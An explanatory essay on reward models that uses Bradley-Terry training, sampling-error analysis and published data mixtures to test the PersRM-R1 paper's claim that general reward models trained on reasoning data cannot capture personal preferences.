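# Whether reward models trained on mathematical and common-sense reasoning data can capture personal preferences

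## Reward models and personal preferences

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that scores or ranks candidate answers to a prompt in place of a human judge. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and to choose among a chatbot's answers, because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy model. A general-purpose reward model learns from the pooled judgments of many people and judges answers the same way for every user, while a personalised one uses information about a particular user to judge answers for that person. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersRM-R1* that general-purpose models fall short at capturing what one person likes, which is part of the reason researchers have built personalised ones.

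Suppose Ruth and Tomas each ask a chatbot why water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains. Ruth wants one line saying that the air pressure is lower there. Tomas wants a full explanation. Water boils when its vapour pressure matches the pressure of the air above it. At 3,000 metres, the air pressure is roughly 70 per cent of its sea-level value, so water boils at about 90 °C instead of 100 °C, and pasta takes longer to cook. Both answers are correct, but each person would be annoyed to get the other's.

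### What the score is for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, the policy model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights so that answers with high numbers become more likely. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and r(x, y) for the score, training tries to raise

average of r(x, y) − β × (drift from the starting model)

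The drift term keeps the policy model close to its starting version, and the developer sets the term's strength with β. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the method, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in classical reinforcement learning, except that developers have to learn this reward from people's choices. Errors in the reward model therefore carry over to the policy model. If r(x, y) is higher for long explanations than for short ones, the policy model will move towards long explanations for both Ruth and Tomas.

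Best-of-N selection uses the same score and leaves the policy model's weights alone. The policy model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Take N = 4 and the boiling question. An answer that blames the cold mountain air scores −1.5, a correct but rambling one 0.1, the one-liner 0.4 and the worked-through answer 1.2. The system returns the worked-through answer, and it does so whoever is asking. (Developers can also collect the winners over many prompts and train the policy model on them, which goes by the name of rejection sampling.)

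### From choices to scores

The scores come from comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one, and the pair, with its label, becomes a training example. To get from picks to numbers, most developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a hidden strength and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B at A's share of the two strengths combined. If we write each strength as exp(r), so that r can be any number at all, the chance becomes

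P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the scores matters; adding ten to both changes nothing. Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual picks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs, the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

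In the earlier example, the worked-through answer scored 1.2 and the one-liner 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a 69 per cent probability to the annotator picking the longer answer. If the annotator does pick it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picks the one-liner, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17. The size of the loss gradient on each score is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the answer that was not picked. Ruth's choice of the one-liner would therefore narrow the gap between the scores with a gradient of 0.69, while Tomas's choice of the longer answer would widen it with a gradient of 0.31.

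Suppose 100 annotators judge this pair and 70 choose the longer answer. The average loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.70, so the scores settle at a gap of about 0.85. Two different populations could produce that gap: one in which seventy people always choose the longer answer and thirty never do, and one in which everyone chooses it 70% of the time. A score that depends only on x and y cannot distinguish them, so it cannot capture the fact that Ruth, who is one of the thirty, never prefers the longer answer.

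The problem comes from an assumption made when developers fit Bradley and Terry's formula to pooled data, not from the formula by itself. The assumption is that preferences are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects, so it matters what the answers were but not who chose between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's premises, along with the premise that a single number determines preference. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course says plainly that such premises fit people badly, since people's preferences drift, depend on framing and have several dimensions. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that worked early on and stuck.

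Researchers usually grade a finished reward model by pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a model gets full credit even if it scores the preferred answer only slightly higher. Pairwise accuracy is also meaningless unless we know whose preferences supplied the labels. The scores above for the boiling pair match Tomas's label but not Ruth's, and on a test set of only such pairs, the same model would get 100 per cent for him and zero for her.

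### What goes in and what comes out

A scalar reward model takes a prompt x and one answer y and returns a single number, without reasons. Its developers build it by adding an output layer to a language model. The language model condenses the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, e(x, y), and the output layer multiplies each number by its own learned weight, from a list v, and adds up the results: r(x, y) = v · e(x, y). To rank Ruth's one-liner against Tomas's explanation, one runs the model on each answer and compares the two scores.

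A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. It usually takes the prompt and both answers as input and names the better answer, as a rule at the end of its output. The simplest version is an ordinary chatbot instructed to judge, which researchers call LLM-as-a-judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, also describes hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. Because the input contains both answers, their order can affect the verdict, so *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for reward models, shuffles the order before computing pairwise accuracy. For scalar models, it checks whether the preferred answer got the strictly higher score.

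Reasoning reward models are generative models trained to reason in writing before giving a verdict. In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the model first classifies the prompt as "reasoning" or "chat". If the prompt is a reasoning task, such as a math or coding problem, the model solves it and checks both candidate answers against its own solution. If it is chat, the model writes a list of weighted criteria, justifies the weights, compares the answers on each criterion and names a winner. During reinforcement learning, a verdict that matches the recorded label earns +1 and any other verdict earns −1, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

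Suppose that RM-R1 treats the boiling question as chat, and that its criteria put half of the weight on accuracy and divide the rest between brevity and depth. Both answers are accurate, so the outcome depends on that division. The input contains no information about which division is right for Ruth, and more reasoning does not supply it. The model's instructions also begin with a direction to act as an "impartial judge", which is the opposite of giving a personal verdict.

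### Telling the model who is asking

A reward model is user-blind when it scores an answer without any information about who will read it, and r(x, y) is the notation for that case. When the model does get user information, the notation is r(x, y | user), where the bar stands for "given". Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, set the two side by side, and the loss keeps its shape:

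loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen | user) − r(x, rejected | user))

The one-line answer can now score 1.5 for Ruth and 0.3 for Tomas, with the scores reversed for the worked-through answer. The answer about cold air still scores lowest for both.

A reward model is user-blind if its input contains no information about the user, so any of the designs above can be user-blind or not. A general-purpose model can also take information about the user into account. For example, a general-purpose generative model that is given a paragraph about Ruth before it judges is not user-blind, even though nobody trained it for her or for anyone like her. It may not use that information well.

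User information usually takes one of three forms.

Writing samples are texts that the person has written. Li and colleagues give their model one or a few of them along with the prompt and the two answers, and the model scores how closely each answer matches the writer's style. *PrefReward* (2026) similarly defines a user's history as a set of past prompts, each with the text that the user produced. For Ruth, this might be three two-line emails. People do not always like to read the kind of text they write, so these emails are only indirect evidence of her preferences. Many people who send two-line emails, for example, want a long explanation when they are learning something.

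A profile describes the person. It may be a plain-language persona ("experienced hiker, wants the answer first"), which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the ways to personalise a language model. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) use a person's standing on Schwartz's basic human values and select the values relevant to the question. Ma and colleagues build a profile by retrieving the ten earlier questions from the user that are most relevant to the new one. A profile helps only if it covers the point at issue. One that records Ruth's politics and profession in detail may contain nothing about how long she likes her answers.

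Past choices are pairs of answers with the person's pick marked. Wang and colleagues use this form because explicit descriptions of what users prefer are often unavailable. It is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence because it records the same kind of choice that the model has to predict, but someone still has to interpret it. If Ruth picked the shorter answer in each of four pairs, she may like short answers, or the longer ones may have contained mistakes.

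### What "subjective" can mean

Poole and Jahanbakhsh call a task such as giving advice subjective because it often has no single correct answer. This is reasonable, but "subjective" covers at least three situations that require different things from a reward model.

Trained judges can agree about quality even when no calculation can settle the question. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines "taste" as telling good from bad under a written standard of craft, coherence and fitness for the brief, where a label holds if at least two thirds of an expert panel back it. By such a standard, a panel of science editors would judge the rambling answer to the boiling question worse than the one-liner, and Ruth and Tomas would probably agree. A user-blind model can learn such judgments because the label does not change with the reader.

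Some preferences are shared by a group. Physics teachers, for example, may mostly want the mechanism, while hikers may mostly want the cooking time. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) expect disagreement over whether a sentence is evaluative religious speech to follow the labellers' geography and demographics. They treat such disagreement as signal to be kept and analysed, whereas a majority vote would discard it. To predict a group's preference, a model needs information about which group is involved. Even then, it can predict only a tendency, since a physics teacher in a hurry may not want the mechanism.

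A panel or survey cannot show that one person's taste is wrong. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, a psychology paper, ties "private taste" to an individual's own history of experiences and "shared taste" to agreement between people. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) distinguishes three ways people can differ. They may value the same qualities but weight them differently. Some may value the opposite end of a scale from most other people, so the population average gets the direction of their preference wrong. Or a person may like or dislike a particular item in a way that its position on the shared scales does not predict.

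Two people who value the same qualities can rank answers differently because they weight those qualities differently. Suppose a one-line answer scores 0.9 for brevity and 0.2 for depth, while a longer, worked-through answer scores 0.2 for brevity and 0.9 for depth. Ruth and Tomas value both qualities, but Ruth gives brevity twice the weight of depth and Tomas does the reverse. For Ruth, the one-line answer totals 2 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 2.0 and the longer answer totals 1.3. For Tomas, the totals are reversed. Neither has unusual values, but no single ranking of the two answers is right for both.

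Judging whether a mathematics answer is correct is different. If one answer gives 17 × 24 as 408 and another gives 398, then 408 is right for Ruth, for Tomas and for every panel, and an annotator who picks 398 has made a mistake. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement over such easily checked facts, like the number of times a name occurs in a document, as noise to be removed. A verifiable pair is a training pair in which one answer is correct and the other is wrong, whoever is asked. Ranking such a pair requires no information about the user, so a user-blind model is at no disadvantage. But not every pair of mathematics answers is verifiable. If two solutions to the same problem are both correct, but one gives only 408 and the other shows every step, Ruth and Tomas will disagree again about which is better.

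## The claim and the experiment behind it

Li and colleagues follow their main results with a hypothesis about other people's reward models. Existing ones, they write, are "typically trained on datasets focused on mathematical or common-sense reasoning" and lack both the architecture and the data design needed to capture personal preferences. They take their scores as support for the hypothesis and conclude that the field needs specialised personalised reward models. The passage takes up two sentences and makes three claims:

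1. General-purpose reward models learn mostly from mathematical or common-sense reasoning data, which does not prepare them to judge personal preferences.
2. The architecture of these models is also unsuited to the task.
3. Capturing personal preferences therefore requires specialised reward models.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. Even if existing reward models have the wrong training data and the wrong design, a larger general model with a few of Ruth's emails in its prompt might still predict which answer she picks. The argument also needs the premise that only specialised training will work, and a single general model that does as well as a specialised one would refute that premise. Any low score could also arise because the model is user-blind.

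### Building PersRM-R1

PersRM-R1 scores two answers to a prompt by how closely each matches the style of a text by one writer. Li and colleagues treat this as a measure of personal preference, but they labeled the answers according to how they had produced each one, without asking the writers which they liked.

The preferred answer, y⁺, is either another text by the same author, written for a different prompt, or a passage by the author in which a language model has replaced only five or six words with close synonyms. The rejected answer, y⁻, may be a text by a different author. It may also be a continuation of the prompt by a language model instructed to be unpredictable, absurd or even surreal and to avoid factual accuracy. The third kind of rejected answer is a language model's attempt to imitate the author with e as a guide, and the researchers expect these to be the hard cases. For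 an author named Ruth, e might be an email in which she turns down a meeting, y⁺ her email about a broken boiler, and y⁻ a chatbot's imitation of her.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, wrote the synthetic answers. It then wrote a reasoning trace for each pair, containing a list of criteria, a step-by-step comparison of each answer with e, and a score for each answer, typically from 1 to 10. The researchers kept only the traces in which y⁺ got the higher score.

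Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the surviving traces. With V for a trace and its two scores, this stage raises the average of

log p(V | x, e, y⁺, y⁻)

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model wrote its own evaluations of the pairs and earned a reward for each:

- −1 if the output broke the required format
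- 0 if the format was right but y⁺ did not get the higher score (a tie counts as a failure)
- +1 if the format was right and y⁺ got the higher score

The algorithm for this stage, group relative policy optimisation, samples eight evaluations of the same pair, subtracts the group's mean reward from each evaluation's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If five of the eight rank the pair correctly, two get it wrong and one breaks the format, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Each correct evaluation then gets +0.71, each wrong one −0.71 and the malformed one −2.12. Training makes evaluations with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. When all eight are correct, they all get zero, so the pair provides no training signal. The reasoning itself earns no reward, so training changes it only to the extent that it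 is associated with correct or incorrect scores.

The texts came from CCAT, a collection of news articles by 50 authors, and CMCC, a collection of emails, essays, blog posts, interview transcripts and chat logs by 21 authors. The training set has about 17,200 pairs from 63 authors, and the validation set has 200 pairs from three more. The standard test set has 334 pairs from the remaining five authors, three from CCAT and two from CMCC. Since no author appears in both training and testing, the model cannot score well by memorising anyone's habits.

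A second, cross-domain test set has 439 pairs from blogs, interviews and chats, genres that Li and colleagues kept out of training. It uses only three authors, all from CMCC. Two are the CMCC authors in the standard test, and the third comes from the validation set.

### The scores

The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. RRM, like RM-R1, is a general-purpose reasoning reward model. The "Instruct" models are ordinary chat models told to act as judges.

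| Model | Kind | News | Mixed genres | Unseen genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 67.8 | 69.2 | 64.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 65.7 | 68.1 | 62.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 65.3 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | chat model | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | chat model | 86.4 | 87.1 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | chat model | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
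| RM-R1-7B | general reasoning | 89.8 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| RRM-7B | general reasoning | 87.2 | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| PersRM-R1-3B | personalised | 91.8 | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| PersRM-R1-7B | personalised | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised stage only | personalised | 86.1 | 87.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement stage only | personalised | 83.7 | 84.2 | 80.2 |

Specialised training raises Qwen2.5-7B's score by 16 to 20 points and enables the 3-billion-parameter version of PersRM-R1 to beat a general chat model ten times its size. Li and colleagues also gave the models three texts by the author instead of one. Qwen2.5-7B gained up to 3.8 points from this, while PersRM-R1-7B and Llama-3.1-70B gained at most half a point.

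### Sampling error

Before we read anything into gaps of two or three points, we need to know how far such figures move by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of p is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval runs from p − 1.96 × SE to p + 1.96 × SE. For an accuracy of 94% on 334 pairs, the standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 334), or 1.3 points, which gives a margin of about 2.5 points either way. The margin for PersRM-R1-7B on the 439 cross-domain pairs is also about 2.5.

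The news and mixed-genre columns split the 334 pairs, so each has a wider margin of error than the full set. Li and colleagues do not report the split, but if each column had 167 pairs, the margin for a score of 94% would be 3.6 points.

The reported accuracies are hard to reconcile with the number of test pairs. With three texts instead of one, PersRM-R1-7B goes from 93.8 to 94.1 on news, and Llama-3.1-70B goes from 94.3 to 94.6 on mixed genres. For one extra correct pair to change accuracy by so little, each column would need more than 250 pairs. The two columns would then need more than 500 in total, but the paper gives only 334. The printed figures may be averages over several runs, which the paper does not mention, or the test sets may not be the size it gives. Averaging over runs would remove some of the noise in the models' outputs, but not the noise from the choice of test pairs.

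If we treat the two models' scores as independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Still assuming 167 pairs per column, PersRM-R1-7B leads RM-R1-7B by 4.0 ± 5.9 points on news, 6.4 ± 6.0 on mixed genres and 2.6 ± 3.8 on unseen genres. When the news and mixed-genre pairs are pooled, the lead is 5.2 ± 4.2. The specialised model is therefore probably better than the best general one of its size, but the evidence is weak, especially for unseen genres. Llama-3.1-70B leads PersRM-R1-7B by half a point on news, but the margin of error is about 5 points, so this doesn't show that either model is better.

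These margins are wider than they need to be, because both models judged the same pairs. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and computing the standard error of those differences. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, and taking the differences cancels out that shared variation. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin on unseen genres would shrink from 3.8 to 2.7, still just above the lead of 2.6. Calculating the actual margin requires both models' verdicts on each pair, not just their accuracies.

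The small number of authors, however, widens the margin of error, because pairs from one author are not independent. If a journalist has an unmistakable style, a model will get most of that journalist's pairs right, so those pairs provide less evidence than their number suggests. Miller's correction for grouped questions multiplies the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group, assumed equal, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 334 pairs from five authors, m is about 67. Even a ρ of 0.05 would then roughly double the standard error, and the margin of 2.5 points would become 5.3. The factor 1.96 also assumes many groups. For five groups it should be nearer 2.8, which brings the margin to about 7.5 points.

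ρ could be close to zero, in which case the simple margin stands, but Miller found that grouping more than tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. Too-small errors are common in the field. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

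### Does the conclusion follow?

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is a serious counterexample to the argument. Nobody trained it to compare personal styles, yet it matches PersRM-R1-7B in all three columns. On this test, either specialised training or a larger general model is enough to reach 94%.

The Llama-3.1-70B result still counts against the conclusion that specialised models are needed, although Llama is a chat model and so does not test the premise about reward models trained on reasoning data. Efficiency is a better argument for specialised models. A reward model has to score every candidate answer during training, and a model with 7 billion parameters needs far less computing power to do this than one with 70 billion. Li and colleagues stress this advantage, and their results support it, but saving computing power does not show that general models are unable to capture personal preferences.

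RM-R1-7B and RRM-7B, two reward models trained on general reasoning data, score 87 to 90% at judging personal style. They outperform a general chat model with 32 billion parameters and score 10 to 17 points above Qwen2.5-7B. These results contradict the premise that training on general reasoning leaves a reward model unable to judge personal style, since what the two models learned carried over to a task they were not trained on.

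In an ablation, the researchers ran each training stage alone. After supervised training on the personal data, Qwen2.5-7B scores 86.1, 87.7 and 82.2. RM-R1-7B, which was not trained on any of that data, scores 3.7, 0.5 and 7.5 points higher. The reinforcement stage alone does worse than the supervised stage alone, and only the combination of the two outperforms RM-R1-7B.

Li and colleagues conclude that PersRM-R1 does more than copy its teacher, because reinforcement learning adds 7 to 10 points to what supervised training achieved. That seems right. Yet the specialised model learned to reason about style from the traces of a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The results table omits this teacher's accuracy, which would have been the most natural comparison.

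Two missing experiments would have separated the effect of the personal data from that of the training procedure. One would run the same two stages on 17,200 ordinary preference pairs, and the other would start from RM-R1-7B and add the personal data. Without them, RM-R1-7B is the closest control, and the difference in scores between it and PersRM-R1-7B (4.0, 6.4 and 2.6 points) is only a rough estimate of what the personal data contributed, because the two models also differ in the amount of training and the instructions they follow.

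### What the scalar models received

The scalar models all score below 70%, which seems to be the strongest evidence for the premise about architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that such models cannot distinguish personal differences well, but whether the scores show this depends on what the models were given.

The paper does not make clear whether the scalar models received the author's text e. An appendix describes their input as a query and one response, without mentioning e. If that description is literal, the scalar models had no information about the user, and their scores do not show how a scalar model would use a writing sample. But the same appendix also omits e when it describes the input of generative models as a query and two responses, and those models must have received it, since the researchers varied the number of texts from one to three. "Query" may therefore mean the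 prompt and the sample together.

If the scalar models did not receive the sample, they could still score above 50%, because some rejected answers are bad by anyone's standards. If a third of the pairs contained a surreal continuation and a model got all of those right while scoring 50% on the rest, its accuracy would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%. The real proportions are unknown, but the scalar models scored around 67%.

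Even if the scalar models did receive this information ahead of the prompt, they had still been trained to score how well an answer responds to a prompt. Here the preferred answer was often a text that the author had written for a different prompt, so a model that gives it a lower score for being off topic is working as trained. The generative models received written instructions to compare styles, which scalar models are not trained to follow.

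The comparison changes the output layer, the instructions, the training and possibly the input all at once. A test of architecture alone would compare PersRM-R1 with a scalar model trained on the same 17,200 pairs, with e in its input. The experiment includes no such model. PersRM-R1 also has no architectural advantage over RM-R1 or RRM, since all three are reasoning reward models.

### How hard the pairs are

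An accuracy of 94% is impressive only if the pairs are difficult. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the similarity between the author's text and each kind of answer from 0 to 10, using 300 samples per kind. Other texts by the same author averaged 9.41 and the versions with swapped synonyms 9.39. Imitations averaged 5.89, texts by other authors 3.86 and surreal continuations 2.41. The researchers present these gaps as a sign of good data, but even the imitations, which were the hard cases, averaged 3.5 points below the preferred answers.

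Some of that distance may have little to do with the individual author. Every preferred answer is human writing, apart from a few synonyms, while two of the three kinds of rejected answer are machine-written. A model could get those pairs right by picking the human text, without using e. Results from Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, suggest that this is easy. They asked several language models to imitate authors from five samples each and ran the results through GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text. On news articles from the CCAT50 collection, GPTZero classed all the human articles as human, but it did so for at most 31% of any model's imitations and for fewer than one in a thousand of GPT-4o's. They did not test Qwen2.5-72B, so its figures could differ.

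When both texts in a pair are written by humans, a model can use another shortcut, the topic. Wang, Tripto and colleagues trained classifiers to name the author of a CCAT50 article, then gave them articles that language models had written from a summary of the content, with no sample of the author's style. The classifiers still ranked the true author among the top five of fifty candidates 84 to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers write that this is probably because journalists cover distinct topics. A model that compares a journalist's article with two others could therefore be right most of the time by picking the one on the same topic.

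Easy pairs can raise a score considerably. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave models almost the same task, which was to decide which of two candidates was closer in style to a reference text. It used 636 reference texts from eight collections and varied the candidates. GPT-4.1 scored 96.1% when the wrong candidate came from a different author and a different kind of writing, such as a song lyric against a news report. It scored 80.7% when both candidates were human texts of the same kind, and 67.8% when a language model had written both, one with a sample of the author's style and one without.

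BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts shared word sequences, scored 86.9%, 70.0% and 63.1% on the same three tests. Its score on the easiest test is higher than those of most of the 7-billion-parameter models in Li and colleagues' table, but the two studies used different texts and instructions, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3% on news in the PersRM-R1 experiment but 26.3% on same-kind human texts for Jangra and colleagues, which is far below chance and suggests trouble with the instructions or the answer format. Still, it would be surprising if a 7-billion-parameter model reached 94% on pairs as hard as those on which GPT-4.1 scored 80.7%.

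The last test, with two machine-written candidates, is the closest to what a reward model does in practice, because the policy model writes all the answers that the reward model compares. PersRM-R1 was never tested on such a pair. Pref-LaMP, a later benchmark, at least replaces the machine-written negatives with human-written ones.

A smaller worry is that the paper does not mention shuffling the order of the answers. If y⁺ usually held the same position in training and testing, PersRM-R1 could have learned to favour that position, an advantage that models without this training would not have.

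### Writing and liking

All of this concerns how well the test measures style. Li and colleagues make a claim about preferences, which requires separate evidence that results about style also apply to preferences.

*Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023) notes that judges who are not the target user struggle to rate personalisation, so it asks instead whether the user wrote the text, a question with an objective answer. *PersonalBench* (2026) still uses a similar test, in which a language model reads a user's post and a generated text and decides whether the same person could have written both, ignoring the topic. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) also builds on the link between what people prefer and how they write.

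The substitute makes sense for a ghostwriting tool, since the user wants text that could pass as their own. Even then, people do not always choose the text that is most like them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from each writer's stated views, notes or draft, and the writers could edit it. The writers preferred the AI paragraph for communicating their opinion in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, with no strict preference in the rest. The PersRM-R1 labels always rank the author's own text above the machine's, a rule that would have matched the writers' stated preferences in this study about one time in six.

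*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports evidence on the other side. When a writing assistant matched its suggestions to a sample of the user's prose, users' sense of ownership rose by about 0.43 points and their use of AI text by about 5 percentage points. So a writing sample carries some information about what its author will accept, though an effect of that size leaves a lot unexplained.

Part of the difficulty is that people's own sense of similarity differs from how others measure it. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, collected 314 conversations between people and chatbots, half about emotional experiences and half about factual topics. Users rated how much they liked each conversation and how closely the chatbot's style matched their own. These ratings were strongly correlated (0.75 and 0.67). When outsiders rated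 the similarity, their ratings correlated with the users' liking at −0.19 for emotional conversations and 0.19 for factual ones, neither distinguishable from zero.

That contrast probably overstates the difference. The outsiders rated only 96 of the conversations and hardly agreed among themselves, which would weaken any correlation. Users may also have felt that a chatbot talked like them because they had enjoyed the conversation. But GPT-4o did little better than the outsiders, as its similarity ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with the users' ratings. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found a similar gap among people who edited machine-written drafts. They felt that the result captured their style, while automatic measures placed it closer to machine text than to their own writing. PersRM-R1 learned from authorship labels and a language model's traces, so it scores similarity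 as measured from outside.

The link is weaker still for reading, as with Ruth's two-line emails. Li and colleagues describe a case in which an author had built a whole essay on gender discrimination around a personal story about working as a male secretary. PersRM-R1 detected this and gave the higher score to the answer that argued in the same way. This is a perceptive judgment of style, but someone who argues from personal experience may ask a chatbot about discrimination to get statistics instead.

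## What general-purpose reward models are trained on

The first premise of the PersRM-R1 argument is that existing reward models learn mostly from mathematical or common-sense reasoning. Several developers have published the data mixtures behind their reward models, and these show that the premise is entirely true of one model below and false of another.

### The mixtures

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled 81,973 pairs for *Skywork-Reward*, a number usually rounded to 80,000. *RM-R1* and *RRM* later reused the collection. Some 73% of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of datasets whose prompts and answers were both written by language models. Magpie's mathematics pairs number 29,657, or 36% of the whole collection, and adding its coding and reasoning pairs brings the share to 51%. The researchers deliberately favored mathematics and coding, keeping the top-scoring 30% of Magpie's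 pairs in those categories but only 10% of the rest. Creative writing makes up 794 pairs, or about 1% of the total.

The remaining 22,434 pairs have little to do with mathematics. HelpSteer2 covers general helpfulness, WildGuardMix covers the refusal of harmful requests, and OffsetBias contains rejected answers that look polished but have specific errors.

A year later, for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, the same group (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) built a collection very different in size and content. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their main models on 26 million of them. The table shows the percentage of pairs in each category for the Magpie part of the first collection and for all 40 million pairs of the second. A language model assigned the categories in the second, and human checkers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample of 500.

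| Task | Skywork-Reward (Magpie part) | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.8 | 7.5 |
| Coding | 13.8 | 32.7 |
| Information seeking | 13.2 | 40.4 |
| Advice seeking | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Reasoning | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| Role playing | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Mathematics and reasoning together make up less than a tenth of the newer collection. The largest category is information seeking, which would include the question about boiling water.

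Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 on 72,146 pairs. Most come from the Skywork collection. Another 10,000 come from Math-DPO-10K, which pairs correct solution steps with erroneous ones, and 8,000 from Code-Preference-Pairs, which pairs working code with code containing a deliberate bug. The researchers class 66% of the mixture as reasoning, which is probably too high because they count every pair from one large Magpie subset, and Magpie also contains requests for advice and information. They left out another subset, about a third of the Skywork collection, after noticing that its rejected answers always contained a formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. A reward model can get such pairs right by looking for the marker, without learning anything about mathematics or taste.

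*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), which introduced RRM, describes a pool of about 420,000 pairs. About 180,000 come from questions with checkable answers. Two small reasoning models answered each question several times, a rule-based program marked the answers, and the researchers paired right answers with wrong answers to the same question. The rest are 80,000 Skywork pairs, 80,000 from the open collection Tülu 3, and 80,000 that GPT-4o labelled.

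Each model's training mix differed from the pool. RRM-32B drew on the four sources in a ratio of 5:1:1:1, with Skywork supplying the five parts, so only one pair in eight came from the checkable questions. The stated ratio for RRM-7B, the version in the PersRM-R1 comparison, is 5:1:1, which leaves those pairs out. If pairs were drawn evenly from Skywork, about a quarter of RRM-7B's pairs were still Magpie mathematics. RRM-7B also started from a Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, so its scores reflect reasoning training outside the preference pairs.

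AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model trained on mathematics. *AceMath* (2024) reports that the AceMath reward models were trained on 356,000 problems with six answers each, some correct and some wrong. Fourteen language models wrote candidate answers, and a program marked most of them by comparing the final result with a reference answer from GPT-4o-mini. A problem with k correct answers yields k × (6 − k) pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. That is 5 to 9 pairs per problem, or 1.8 to 3.2 million in total.

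Even here, some labels are wrong. The reference answer may be wrong, and the program sometimes rejects a correct answer in an unusual format, such as 0.5 for ½. To reduce these errors, the researchers had another reward model rank the candidates, then sampled from the highest-scoring correct answers and the lowest-scoring wrong ones. They also added short, simple solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems, so that the model would judge terse reasoning as accurately as long reasoning. This is sensible for mathematics, but it trains the model to ignore length, the quality that matters to Ruth.

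The premise about training data is therefore right about AceMath, partly right about Skywork-Reward and RM-R1, and wrong about Skywork-Reward-V2. The common-sense part has less support because neither of the two task lists has a category for common-sense reasoning, though some of it may be filed under "reasoning". Outsiders cannot check the premise for some models. For example, InternLM2-7B-Reward, another scalar model in the PersRM-R1 table, belongs to a series trained on 2.4 million pairs that its developers have not released.

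### What a pair teaches

The number of mathematics pairs in a mixture only roughly measures how much of it is about correctness. In the Magpie data, an earlier reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer was labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring rejected. Nobody checked that the rejected answer was wrong, so the two may both be correct. In that case, the pair trains a model to prefer the layout or length that ArmoRM scored higher.

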